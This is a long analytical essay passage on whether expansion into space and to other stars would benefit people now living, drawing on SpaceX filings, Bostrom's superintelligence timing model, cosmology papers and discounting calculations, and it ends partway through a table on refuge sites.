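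Some of the motives in the prospectus have little to do with profit. SpaceX says it wants to make life multiplanetary so that humanity does not share the fate of the dinosaurs. Musk, its chief executive, will receive a billion shares if the company's market value reaches certain levels and a permanent colony on Mars has at least a million inhabitants. Another 302 million shares depend on market value and on data centers beyond Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The larger award is for settlement, which has no obvious paying customers. But Musk controls the company's shareholder votes, so the awards are better evidence of what one living person wants than of what most investors would fund. Governments may also pay for the strategic advantages of arriving first, which a November podcast from Forethought discusses.

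None of this shows whether anyone would invest in settling other stars. SpaceX lists asteroid mining and transport to Mars among its future markets, but nothing outside the solar system. Investors who accept the risk of waiting until the 2030s for a return might refuse to wait until the 2080s. These figures also would not include people who would pay for a distant colony on moral grounds.

### From the Moon to a swarm around the Sun

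If SpaceX met its goal of adding 100 gigawatts in space each year, each year's addition would equal about 0.5 percent of humanity's present energy use. At that pace, matching present use would take 200 years. Faster growth needs factories in space that build more factories out of local materials.

The Moon is the obvious place to start because escaping its gravity takes about one twenty-second of the energy per kilogram that escaping Earth's does. It also has no air, so an electromagnetic track could launch cargo directly into space. SpaceX says a lunar presence would let it add terawatts of computing each year. At 100 kilowatts per ton, one terawatt would require 10 million tons of satellites, or 100,000 Starship flights if everything came from Earth. Asteroids offer metals and even weaker gravity, but sunlight in the middle of the main asteroid belt is only about a seventh as strong as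 it is at Earth, so industry would probably ship much of the material closer to the Sun.

The last step is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A civilization that uses all the energy of its star is called Type II on the Kardashev scale. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of its million satellites as a "first step" toward that status. If each satellite delivered 100 kilowatts, together they would use only about one part in 4 quadrillion of the Sun's output.

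#### How fast industry could double

Present energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's whole output. The time this takes depends almost entirely on the speed of doubling:

| Growth in energy use | Time to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs | Time to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 136 years | about 1,000 years |
| Doubling every five years | 30 years | 220 years |
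| Doubling every year | 6 years | 44 years |
| Doubling every week | 6 weeks | 10 months |

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates that the industrial system could double every year if robots and AI made labor free. Binder uses input-output tables, which record how much each American industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself. Suppose a group of factories makes new machinery each year worth 70 percent of its own value, after replacing whatever wears out. If the owners reinvest all of it, the group doubles in about a year. Binder says in a Forethought podcast that the yearly figure holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

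Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, also considers weekly doubling. They describe reaching it in stages, starting with human workers directed by AI, then self-replicating machines, and then manufacturing that places individual atoms. Weekly doubling could not last long in space, because moving cargo between planets takes months.

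Binder's estimate is the more useful of the two because it starts from real industries, but it also may not apply in space. American factories can draw on suppliers, roads and chip plants all over the world. A lunar factory that has to import its chips can grow only as fast as they arrive. If it makes its own chips, it needs a far larger industry before it can copy itself. Output and energy use may also grow at different rates, since better machines can do more with the same power.

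In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated the speed of the last step. Their plan is to take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors, with each batch powering the mining for the next. The mining takes 31 years, and 99 percent of the material comes out in the last four. If the total mined grew at a steady rate over those four years, it would double about every seven months.

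An original calculation shows that the pace of such a plan depends on how long it takes to build a collector, rather than on energy. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, or 90 if the equipment is 10 percent efficient. If that kilogram became one square meter of collector near Mercury's orbit and turned a third of the sunlight into power, it would produce 90 megajoules in about eight hours. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years to build a collector. That may be slow for advanced robots, but they left out what it would take to refine the material and build the infrastructure.

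Mercury has more than enough material for a complete swarm of solar collectors. At one kilogram per square meter, a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would use about 13 percent of the planet's mass, or 17 times the mass of the asteroid belt. A swarm at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun would have a much smaller area, and the belt could supply almost enough material for it. But a plain black sheet there would reach about 770 degrees Celsius, too hot for ordinary solar panels.

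### What the swarm would be worth to living people

A complete swarm would leave Earth in the dark, so people who live there would insist on a gap. The swarm would lose almost no energy through the gap, because Earth intercepts less than one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light.

People could not bring much of the swarm's power to Earth, because of the same heat limit that drove industry into space. People on Earth would benefit mainly from what the swarm computed, such as new medicines and designs. Anyone who wanted to use a full share of the Sun's power personally would have to leave Earth, perhaps as a mind running on one of the swarm's computers. For people who refused to leave, enlarging the swarm would be worthwhile only while the extra computing produced discoveries they cared about.

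People alive today would also have to live long enough to use the Sun's full output. If energy use doubles every year, many of them could live to see this within a normal lifetime. At 3 percent annual growth, nobody could without a very large extension of life. Fast growth also means consuming less in the meantime. If owners spent half of their net output on themselves, their industry would double every two years instead of every year, and they would wait 88 years for the Sun's full output instead of 44.

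Once the swarm is complete, more energy is much harder to get. The solar system's other large store of fuel is Jupiter's hydrogen. Fusing all of it would match the Sun's output for about 70 million years, but no one has a practical way to fuse ordinary hydrogen on an industrial scale. The nearest other Sun-like stars are the two bright members of Alpha Centauri, which together give off about twice as much light as the Sun. Capturing all that light would triple the available energy and add 1.1 units of log utility for someone who already had an equal share of the Sun. But the stars are 4.4 light-years away, so a craft traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 44 years to reach them, which is also how long building the entire swarm would take with yearly doubling.

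## What very long lives would require

The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years, according to Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). That is less than forty-four years, so whether living people ever use a complete swarm, or anything beyond it, depends first on whether medicine can extend their lives. If it can, they might also have a new motive for expansion, because people who expect to live for millions of years may want enough fuel to last that long.

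### From 40 years to 1,400

The paper asks when living people should want superintelligence if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05 to 0.08 percent chance of dying in a given year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If that chance stayed at 0.07 percent forever, people could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). By the same formula, a 2.5 percent annual chance of dying gives 40 remaining years. Bostrom considers the 1,400-year estimate conservative because it leaves out any progress against accidents and infections.

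Two assumptions make the extra years count for less. One is a time preference of 3 percent a year, on top of the risk of dying. With a constant death rate *m* and a discount rate ρ, the remaining years are worth 1 ÷ (*m* + ρ). That comes to 18 years for someone who expects to live 40, and 33 for someone who expects 1,400. A life 35 times as long is thus only 1.8 times as valuable, and living forever would add 2 percent.

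The other assumption is a curvature of 0.26, which applies to quality-adjusted life-years, or years of life weighted by how good they are. Utility is then proportional to *x*^0.74, where *x* is the discounted total, so doubling the total makes it 1.67 times as valuable. Bostrom takes the figure from studies in health economics, which typically find exponents between 0.65 and 0.85. This curvature describes how people value years of life, not consumption, so it doesn't conflict with the higher curvatures that economists use for income. Because it is below 1, utility has no upper limit as the total grows, so only time preference limits how much a very long life can be worth in this model.

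Without either assumption, launching superintelligence immediately would raise life expectancy even if it had almost a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years. Adding the 3 percent discount rate to the same now-or-never choice lowers the highest acceptable risk to 44 percent.

In practice people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In the undiscounted model, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly 2 percentage points, because about 2.5 percent of living people would die during that year. Bostrom tentatively advises developing the capability quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

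### Medicine is urgent, probes are not

About 170,000 people die every day, so if rejuvenation arrives a year late, about 62 million people will miss it. This reasoning is behind Bostrom's 2003 remark that speed might matter to living people. They have good reason to speed up progress in medicine, and in the AI and computing that would help advance it.

Living people don't have the same reason to hurry probes, the uncrewed, self-replicating craft that could build industry around other stars and launch more craft from there. A probe sent to the nearest star would take decades to arrive and could do nothing for a patient on Earth in the meantime, so nobody would die because it left a year late. Ord estimates that a one-year delay puts one galaxy in 5 billion out of reach, and no living person needs those galaxies to stay alive.

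The same AI may well make both rejuvenation medicine and probes possible, so hurrying the medicine could bring forward the ability to launch probes. But people could use the medicine and launch the probes later. Waiting would also become much less risky, because rejuvenation would cut the average person's chance of dying during a year's delay from 2.5 percent, at today's mortality rate, to 0.07 percent.

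Bostrom finds a similar effect for AI. If mortality fell sharply before superintelligence was deployed, the best pause would be longer. It would not be dramatically longer with a 3 percent discount rate, because impatience would then matter more than the risk of death. With a 1.5 percent rate, people would sometimes wait much longer for a safer system.

### Objections to the model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the model considers only people who exist now and almost entirely ignores what they want besides their own well-being. Most people would probably find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a 1,000-year life. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. The paper that presents the model doesn't discuss consent.

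Bostrom says concern for family could roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. Haggstrom replies that this still leaves out concern for future generations. Bostrom leaves that question for later work and says his results do not, on their own, support any particular policy. That is a fair defense of the paper as a study of people's interests, but a poor one for an AI developer who used the 97 percent figure to justify a launch, because living people also have wider preferences, including about future generations.

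Judging policies by average life expectancy causes another problem. A policy that killed 96 percent of people at once and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 56. The 3 percent discount rate is enough to rule out this policy, but not a milder version. Bostrom argues that extra concern for the worst off makes the model less cautious, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain from an early launch.

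Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about 70 but living far beyond that adds little. He replies that they may be confusing age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how anyone would feel about living longer after 800 years.

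Medicine might also defeat aging without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough, or even the clear prospect of one, would justify a longer wait for AI. This strengthens the case for speeding up medicine in particular, rather than every technology that might contribute to it.

### Fuel for ten billion years

Staying alive takes very little fuel. In this original calculation, each person uses 10 kilowatts, about four times today's world average and roughly what an American uses now. Over ten billion years, that comes to 3.2 × 10²¹ joules. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules, so one person would need about 5,000 tonnes of hydrogen for ten billion years, or 700 grams for 1,400 years.

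Jupiter contains about 1.4 × 10²⁷ kilograms of hydrogen. If people could fuse all of it without losses, it would supply 8.3 billion people for

9 × 10⁴¹ joules ÷ 8.3 × 10¹³ watts ≈ 10²⁸ seconds, or about 3.4 × 10²⁰ years.

That is more than 20 billion times the present age of the universe. The conclusion hardly depends on being able to fuse ordinary hydrogen. Deuterium, the rare heavy form of hydrogen, is much easier to fuse, and Jupiter has enough of it for about 10¹⁶ years. Until the Sun burns out, people could also live on sunlight, using less than one part in 4 trillion of it.

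#### If consumption keeps growing

These enormous figures assume that nobody's consumption ever rises. With steady growth at a rate *g*, a stock that would last τ years at the starting rate lasts only ln(1 + *g*τ) ÷ *g* years:

| Yearly growth in each person's energy use | How long Jupiter's hydrogen lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10²⁰ years |
| 0.1 percent | 40,000 years |
| 1 percent | 4,300 years |
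| 3 percent | 1,500 years |

If energy use grew 3 percent a year, people who lived for 1,400 years would use about a sixth of the planet's hydrogen, and the rest would last them only about 60 more years. After about 970 years, they would already need more power than the Sun gives off, so they would have a reason to go to other stars within their own lifetimes.

Growing consumption is a motive for reaching nearby stars, but even the whole galaxy could not sustain exponential growth for long. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines an "Asimov Limit", the point at which a civilization would have to expand at the speed of light to keep its energy supply growing at a constant rate. If stars are evenly spread, their number rises with the cube of the distance, so reaching 3 percent more stars each year requires the frontier's distance from home to grow by about 1 percent a year.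 At 100 light-years, 1 percent is one light-year, so the frontier would be moving at the speed of light. With 1 percent growth, the limit is about 300 light-years away.

The growth is worth having only if people benefit from it. With log utility, each year of 3 percent growth adds 0.03 units of utility, however rich people already are. With curvature 2, growth at that rate brings nearly all of the possible gain in utility within about 150 years.

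#### If every added year counts the same

Someone with a linear preference for years of life, and no time preference, values the trillionth year as much as the next one. Twice the fuel could support a life twice as long, so this person has a reason to collect Jupiter's hydrogen, then the Sun's, then that of every star in reach. Curvature of 0.26 doesn't change this much, since doubling the years still adds two-thirds to their value. A time preference of 3 percent a year does, because it makes everything after the first thousand years worth less than a ten-trillionth of the whole.

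Even people who value years linearly would die long before they ran out of fuel. At Bostrom's death rate of one per 1,400 person-years, only one of today's 8.3 billion people would be left, on average, after about 32,000 years. By then, all of them together would have used less than 6 million tonnes of hydrogen. They should therefore spend on safety first, perhaps including backup copies of themselves, because halving the death rate would double their life expectancy and more fuel would not increase it.

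Distant fuel matters to living people only if they have some chance, even a very small one, of avoiding death almost entirely. A one-in-a-million chance of using a full share of Jupiter's hydrogen is worth 3.4 × 10¹⁴ years in expectation, far more than 1,400 years. People who value every extra year equally can therefore have reason to want very large stores of fuel, but only if they are willing to base their decisions on such remote possibilities.

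### Waiting for a colder universe

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life could go on forever with a finite supply of energy if it slowed down as the universe cooled. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, explain the proposal and argue that it fails.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of, so it could run on colder hardware. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would use half as much energy. Very cold objects shed heat slowly, so the minds would also have to hibernate for a growing share of the time. Suppose their temperature falls in proportion to *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe, and the share of time they spend awake falls in proportion to their temperature. The time they experience then grows as *t*^(1/4), without limit, while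 the total energy they use stays finite. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need only about as much energy in total as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

The discovery that cosmic expansion is accelerating undermines this plan. In an accelerating universe, space has a faint background radiation whose temperature never falls below a fixed minimum, and keeping a mind any colder would take energy. Krauss and Starkman add that the alarm clocks that end each hibernation need power and will eventually break. A mind with a finite memory must also erase old information to make room for new, and erasing always uses energy. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson answered that the core argument still holds if analog computers replace digital ones, though these would still be subject to the minimum temperature. The dispute is about whether life can last forever, and Krauss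 and Starkman agree that beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle last more than 10⁵⁰ years on the energy available.

#### Storing energy for the far future

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest storing energy until the universe is colder, when the same energy could power more computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The cosmic background is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its minimum, near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Earth's mass, converted into energy then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if it were used up today. A civilization with limited wants might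 therefore stay at home and wait, though Sandberg and colleagues warn that it would risk meeting a more expansive one.

The practical gain would be smaller, because below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which the cosmic background will reach in some 270 billion years, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. Waiting only until then would still multiply the computation by about 300 million.

Living people could benefit only if they survived the wait. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a mind could pause itself and experience no delay, so it might discount only the time it lives through. This answers the objection that people are too impatient to value such distant benefits, but a mind could still die while paused. Even if its risk of dying were one in a trillion per year, it would have about a 25 percent chance of surviving 1.4 trillion years.

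Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the main physical argument. A computer that erases information has to put the resulting disorder somewhere, and Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assume that it must go into the cosmic background. But today's universe is full of objects that are out of balance with one another and can absorb more disorder. For instance, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasures and leave the disorder in the cold body. Each bit of unused capacity for disorder allows one erasure at any temperature, so waiting gains nothing. Waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up all these imbalances.

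The reply rests on ordinary thermodynamics and is convincing about the present universe, although Bennett and colleagues are less sure that their model holds in the very distant future. It also implies that someone who wants as much computation as possible should expand to acquire more matter, including cold, inert matter, which could be used to build containers for background radiation. If waiting did multiply the value of energy by 10³⁰, a small store at home would satisfy almost anyone.

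Even this person doesn't need to rush to stop the stars from burning. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light over its lifetime. If future technology can convert matter directly into energy, nearly all of a star's energy will still be available after it stops shining.

### Gathering stars

Cosmic expansion causes a more permanent loss, since it will eventually put every star outside the Local Group beyond reach. In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) proposes retrieving some of them first. A civilization would surround each star with collectors and use the star's light to propel it toward the Local Group, where gravity would hold it.

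The best stars to gather have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Heavier stars would mostly burn out on the way, and lighter ones would often accelerate too slowly to escape the expansion. With a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light, the civilization could gather suitable stars from about 160 million light-years away. Thirty billion years from now, it would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise. Hooper assumes that the civilization can use nearly all of a star's light to move it, but does not specify a method. Reflecting the light in one direction would produce far too little thrust. After a billion years, a star like the Sun would be moving at less than 0.01 percent of the speed of light, compared with 1.2 percent under Hooper's assumption.

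Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, thinks moving the civilization would be easier than moving the stars. The civilization could travel to a rich cluster of galaxies, such as Virgo or Coma, whose gravity already holds a large supply of fuel together, and stay warm there for up to ten trillion years.

People alive today could stay alive without either plan. By Hooper's formulas, one star with a fifth of the Sun's mass shines for more than 500 billion years and gives off about 26 billion times the power that everyone now alive would use at 10 kilowatts each. Several thousand times as much starlight would add about 8 units of log utility, but stars from the edge of the region would take more than a billion years to arrive. Anyone who still wanted them could take time to decide, because by Ord's estimate, waiting for a whole 1,400-year lifetime would put less than one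 in 3 million of the reachable galaxies out of range.

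## How far away resources can be and still benefit their owners

Someone who pays for settling space but stays at home gains only from what is sent back, whether fuel, power or information. The expansion of the universe puts an absolute limit on how far away these can come from. The useful distance is much shorter, because shipments and signals take time to arrive, and the people waiting may be impatient or may die first.

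### The return region

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out the limit that the expansion of space imposes. All the distances in the calculation are present-day ones, which leave out any later stretching of space. On this measure, light that sets out today can cover at most 16.6 billion light-years, however long it travels. (Ord's figure of 16.5 billion comes from slightly different inputs.)

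Olson treats this distance, *R*, as a budget. Anything that takes time uses up as much of the budget as light could have covered in that time. A craft that travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light to a galaxy at distance *d* uses *d* ÷ *v*, and each signal between that galaxy and home uses another *d*. Let Rₙ be the distance at which a new colony and its home can exchange exactly *n* signals before the budget runs out. Then

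Rₙ ÷ v + nRₙ = R, so Rₙ = vR ÷ (1 + vn).

With *n* = 0 this gives *vR*, the farthest the craft can ever get. With *n* = 1 it gives *vR* ÷ (1 + *v*), the distance to the farthest colony that can get a message home. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share of the final volume from which a message can reach home is 1 ÷ (1 + *v*)³.

| Speed of expansion | Farthest colony (billion light-years) | Farthest colony that can signal home (billion light-years) | Share of volume that can signal home |
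|---|---|---|---|
| Close to light speed | 16.6 | 8.3 | 1/8 |
| 50 percent of light speed | 8.3 | 5.5 | 30 percent |
| 26 percent | 4.3 | 3.4 | half |
| 10 percent | 1.7 | 1.5 | 75 percent |

If settlers travel at close to light speed, seven-eighths of their colonies could never get a signal home. Olson notes that even an AI that wanted distant resources only to fortify its home would gain nothing from settling those colonies. Slower craft leave a smaller share of colonies out of contact, but only because they settle much less of the universe.

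Unlike messages, cargo travels slower than light. An original extension of Olson's formula covers cargo that comes home at the same speed as the craft went out. The two trips use 2*d* ÷ *v*, which can't exceed *R*, so *d* can be at most *vR* ÷ 2. That is half as far as the craft could go one way, so whatever the speed, cargo can come home from only one-eighth of the volume the craft could reach. For travel at light speed, Ord had already given a radius of 8.2 billion light-years, which contains about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. These limits assume that craft keep a constant speed. The expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts, which Ord says could cut its range by as much as half.

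Very heavy cargo can't be brought back from as far away. At a tenth of light speed, the formula allows a round trip to 830 million light-years, but Hooper estimates that a civilization could gather stars from only about 160 million light-years away, because stars pick up speed slowly. Sandberg and colleagues consider turning part of the matter in distant galaxies into energy to push the rest home. Only 7.7 percent of the reachable mass would be left, or about a hundredth of that if dark matter and thin gas can't be used as fuel.

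Information is much easier to send than physical resources. Ord imagines a computation spread across 2 billion galaxies, about a million times as many as a natural cluster holds, with every galaxy sending its results to one place. The distant galaxies would have to send their results while the universe was still relatively warm, so they might add little if computing becomes far more efficient in a colder universe. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it will, but Bennett and colleagues disagree.

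These limits do not apply within the Local Group, which gravity holds together. We could exchange only a finite number of signals with galaxies outside it. Olson calculates that the number is about 2,770 for NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light-years away, and about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. The limits hold only if dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant or nearly constant. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there would be no maximum distance.

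A galaxy inside the return region can still be too far away to be useful. By Ord's figures, a craft at constant speed needs about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within its range. A round trip to a given distance uses as much of that range as a one-way trip twice as long, so it would also take about 30 billion years to get anything back from half of the galaxies in the return region.

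### What delay costs

Suppose a star starts to pay its owners *T* years from now. At a yearly discount rate δ, it is worth e^(−δT) times as much as a local star that pays from today. If craft and cargo both travel close to light speed, a star *r* light-years away takes about 2*r* years to pay, so it is worth e^(−2δr) local stars. This value falls exponentially with distance, while the number of stars within reach grows only with the cube. If there are *s* stars per cubic light-year, the total for all distances is

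∫₀^∞ 4πsr² e^(−2δr) dr = πs ÷ δ³.

Even an endless universe full of stars is therefore worth only a finite number of local stars. A common estimate for the density near the Sun is 0.004 stars per cubic light-year. At that density and a discount rate of 3 percent, all the stars are worth about 465 local stars, and 95 percent of that value lies within about 105 light-years. If the only discount is a 1-in-1,400 yearly chance of death, they are worth about 34 million local stars.

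Both totals are probably too high. *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era* (Reylé, Jardine and colleagues, 2023) counts 371 stars within 33 light-years of the Sun, or about 0.0026 per cubic light-year. *The Fifth Catalogue of Nearby Stars (CNS5)* (2022) lists 5,230 stars and gives a density of 0.0023. At that density, the totals fall to about 270 and 20 million.

The larger total also does not account for the galaxy being a thin disk. Everall and Belokurov (2021), in *The Photo-Astrometric Vertical Tracer Density of the Milky Way II*, find that the density of the disk's main layer of stars falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 850 light-years above or below the middle. Correcting for this alone reduces that total from 34 million to about 15 million. The correction hardly affects the total at 3 percent, because the stars that matter at that rate are so close.

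The next table includes the disk and the lower density, and adds slower travel:

| Discount | Out and back near light speed | Out at a tenth of light speed, message back | Out and back at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 260 local stars | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 percent a year | 2,000 | 13 | 2 |
| 1-in-1,400 chance of death only | 8 million | 97,000 | 18,000 |

These totals apply to someone who values resources linearly. With log utility, stars worth 260 local ones would add at most 5.6 units for someone who already had an equal share of the Sun. Most of the stars would also be dim, since about 72 percent of those near the Sun are red dwarfs.

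The value of distant resources to their owners also depends on what the same money could earn at home. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* reports that AI's electricity demand has recently grown by 15 percent a year. If investments in the solar system earned that much, all the other stars together would be worth about as much as two local ones, even with travel near light speed. If industry doubled every year, they would be worth far less than one local star. People who want distant stars for their own benefit therefore have reason to wait until growth at home slows, which it must once they have captured most of the Sun's light.

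*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015) puts the investment needed to start an expansion at a single self-copying probe with detailed enough instructions. The paper adds that anyone who wants to pool resources from several galaxy clusters should hurry, before the expansion of space separates them. But delay can cancel almost any return on that investment. At an annual discount rate of 3 percent, an investment that returns 10¹¹ times what was put in only breaks even if the return takes ln(10¹¹) ÷ 0.03, or about 850 years, to arrive. Nobody could collect a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars in that time. If the future is discounted only for the 1-in-1,400 annual chance of death, the break-even delay is about 35,000 years, but light takes 100,000 years just to cross the galaxy.

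### Living through the wait

Lower mortality would help people who have no time preference. At a death rate of one in a million per year, someone would have about an 86 percent chance of surviving the 150,000 years that a round trip to the far side of the galaxy might take, but only about a 1 percent chance of living to see a cargo from Andromeda. To have an even chance of surviving 30 billion years, long enough to hear from half of the return region, they would need a death rate of about one in 43 billion per year.

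Longer lives would add little to the value of distant stars for impatient people. At a time preference of 3 percent a year, abolishing death would raise that value by only about 7 percent.

People could also pool their claims, so that the shares of those who die pass to the survivors. Suppose half the group dies before a star's resources arrive. Each member then has a 50% chance of receiving a share, but the share would be twice as large, so the expected amount is the same. For people with a linear preference, this cancels the discount for mortality until almost nobody is left, which would take about 32,000 years at Bostrom's death rate. Round trips within that time could reach several billion stars. But nearly all of the gain would go to a handful of survivors, which people with log utility would find much less attractive.

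People could also get round the limit by pausing, as Sandberg and colleagues suggest. If a person is awake for a share *f* of the time and is impatient only while awake, their discount rate per calendar year is *f*ρ + *m*, where ρ is their time preference and *m* is the death rate. With a time preference of 3 percent, someone awake for one year in every hundred would have a discount rate of about 0.1 percent. At the lower star density, this person would value the other stars as much as 3 to 4 million local ones, up from 260.

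People who pause would lose little if the fuel at home stays usable, but they would be separated from any friends who stayed awake. Sandberg and colleagues say a civilization would need some internal coordination to pause, because its members would differ in patience. Pausing also works only for people who are indifferent to calendar time. Someone who wants to see their children grow up, or to follow events at home, would lose something that more resources could not replace.

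#### Slow shipments within the galaxy

Raw materials could be worth shipping between stars in the same galaxy, even without faster-than-light travel, if their owners could wait many millions of years. The cargo could follow slow orbits. At a low enough speed, a mass as large as Jupiter could make the trip by fusing only a moderate part of itself. People in more of a hurry could use up more of the mass to move it faster.

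A rough calculation supports this. Fusing hydrogen turns about 0.7 percent of its mass into energy, so an ideal fusion rocket would expel its exhaust at about 12 percent of the speed of light. If the cargo used its own hydrogen as fuel to reach 1 percent of light speed and then to brake, about 85 percent of its mass would arrive. If it reached 10 percent of light speed instead, about 19 percent would arrive.

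The losses are much smaller than those from the delay. A shipment from 100 light-years away would take 10,000 years at the slower speed, and at Bostrom's death rate only about one owner in 1,300 would live to receive it. The survivors would also have little need for more fuel, since Jupiter could keep everyone alive for a very long time. Slow shipments would mainly interest people who had a death rate near zero and valued each extra ton as much as the one before.

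### Moving the person instead of the matter

Delay matters less to people who travel to the resources themselves. A one-way trip takes half as long as a round trip, and fast travelers experience less time than people at home. By the standard formulas of relativity, a craft that accelerated at one Earth gravity for the first half of the journey and braked at the same rate for the second would cover 100 light-years in about nine years of the traveler's time, and 30,000 light-years in about 20.

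*The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (Heyl 2013) extends the calculation to an expanding universe. A traveler could get 99 percent of the way to the edge of the return region and come back about a century older. By then, 72 billion years would have passed at home, and the Sun would long since have become a white dwarf. If the journey were no more dangerous than ordinary life at Bostrom's death rate, the traveler would have a 93 percent chance of surviving it.

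At the journey's top speed, each kilogram of the craft would have as much kinetic energy as the total energy contained in about 14 billion kilograms of matter at rest. Heyl also calculates that starting to brake one second too early or too late would put the craft about 450 light-years off course. Ord points out that collisions with dust also become more violent at such speeds. Shorter trips at lower speeds are more plausible, but they save less of the traveler's time.

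Sending a person as data would avoid most of this. In the 2022 paper, Olson cites estimates that a human brain contains hundreds of terabytes of information. DNA can already store hundreds of petabytes per gram, so a brain's contents might fit in about a milligram. A probe could carry the data, or build a receiver and wait for a transmission from home. The person would experience no delay, provided they regard the copy at the other end as themselves.

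Travel also changes how much a person can gain. The Milky Way has at least 10¹¹ stars, about 12 for each living person. Someone who gave up an equal share of the Sun for sole use of a similar star would gain 23 units of log utility. Even a red dwarf with a thousandth of the Sun's output would bring a gain of 16. If utility has curvature 2 instead, the gain is negligible, and almost any attachment to home would outweigh it.

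Few people would want a star to themselves if messages to their friends took decades to arrive. They could instead travel as a group, as Loeb proposes for a whole civilization. A thousand people could share a star like the Sun and still gain about 16 units each.

### When colonies carry on by themselves

People who settle around another star can benefit from the resources near their new home. Olson argues that expansion would continue indefinitely if each colony found its own reason to settle the nearest empty star systems. Any expected benefit to the colony would be enough, even if it didn't share or remember the founders' goals.

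At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a star five light-years away that yields resources after ten years is worth 74 percent as much as a local one. A colony could therefore settle the next star for its own benefit, and a long series of such steps could cross the galaxy. Living people who funded a few nearby colonies might start this expansion, even though none of them would have paid for all of it.

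Whether expansion continues after it stops benefiting the original principals depends on who controls the colonies. If the colonies consist only of machines that serve those principals, there is no reason to expand further. Expansion continues if living people or their copies move outward and make their own decisions, or if the colonies contain new people whose wishes count there.

The argument is much weaker for expansion between groups of galaxies. Each step is millions of light-years long, and at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, nothing that takes millions of years is worth funding. A colony would take such a step only if its members hardly discounted the future or cared about distant settlements for their own sake. Olson compares these settlements to great-great-grandchildren, who will never be of practical use to us but whose lives many people still want to go well. This kind of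 concern is the only reason living people who stay at home could have to fund a settlement beyond the return region.

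## Security: refuges, defences and the danger from colonies

A colony that never sent anything home could still benefit living people by making them safer. It might hold copies of them in case a disaster destroyed their home, or help defend that home. But it would also have its own industry, and perhaps its own wishes, which could make it a danger to the people who paid for it.

### Refuges and stored copies

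The usual security argument for settling space is that one disaster can't kill everyone if people live in many places. But these refuges protect humanity more than they protect the people who fund them. If an asteroid destroyed Earth, a city of a million people on Mars might survive, but more than eight billion people would still die. Unless they expect to move there, people on Earth gain from the city mainly through their wider preferences, as with the refuges that Shulman and Thornley discuss.

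Stored copies could protect the funders themselves if they regard a revived copy as the same person. The estimates that Olson cites imply that the record of one brain would take a milligram of DNA, so the records of everyone alive would weigh about eight tonnes. The machinery to revive people would weigh far more, but probes could build it where they arrived.

Several sites are much safer than one if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster destroys each site on average once every *T* years and that people need *r* years to replace it. They lose all the copies only if every site is out of action at once. With *n* sites, this happens on average once every Tⁿ ÷ (n × rⁿ⁻¹) years. The table uses a *T* of 10,000 years and an *r* of 50, and its last column adds a shared disaster that destroys every site once in a million years:

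| Sites | Average time to total loss, independent disasters only | With a shared disaster as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 years | 9,900 years |
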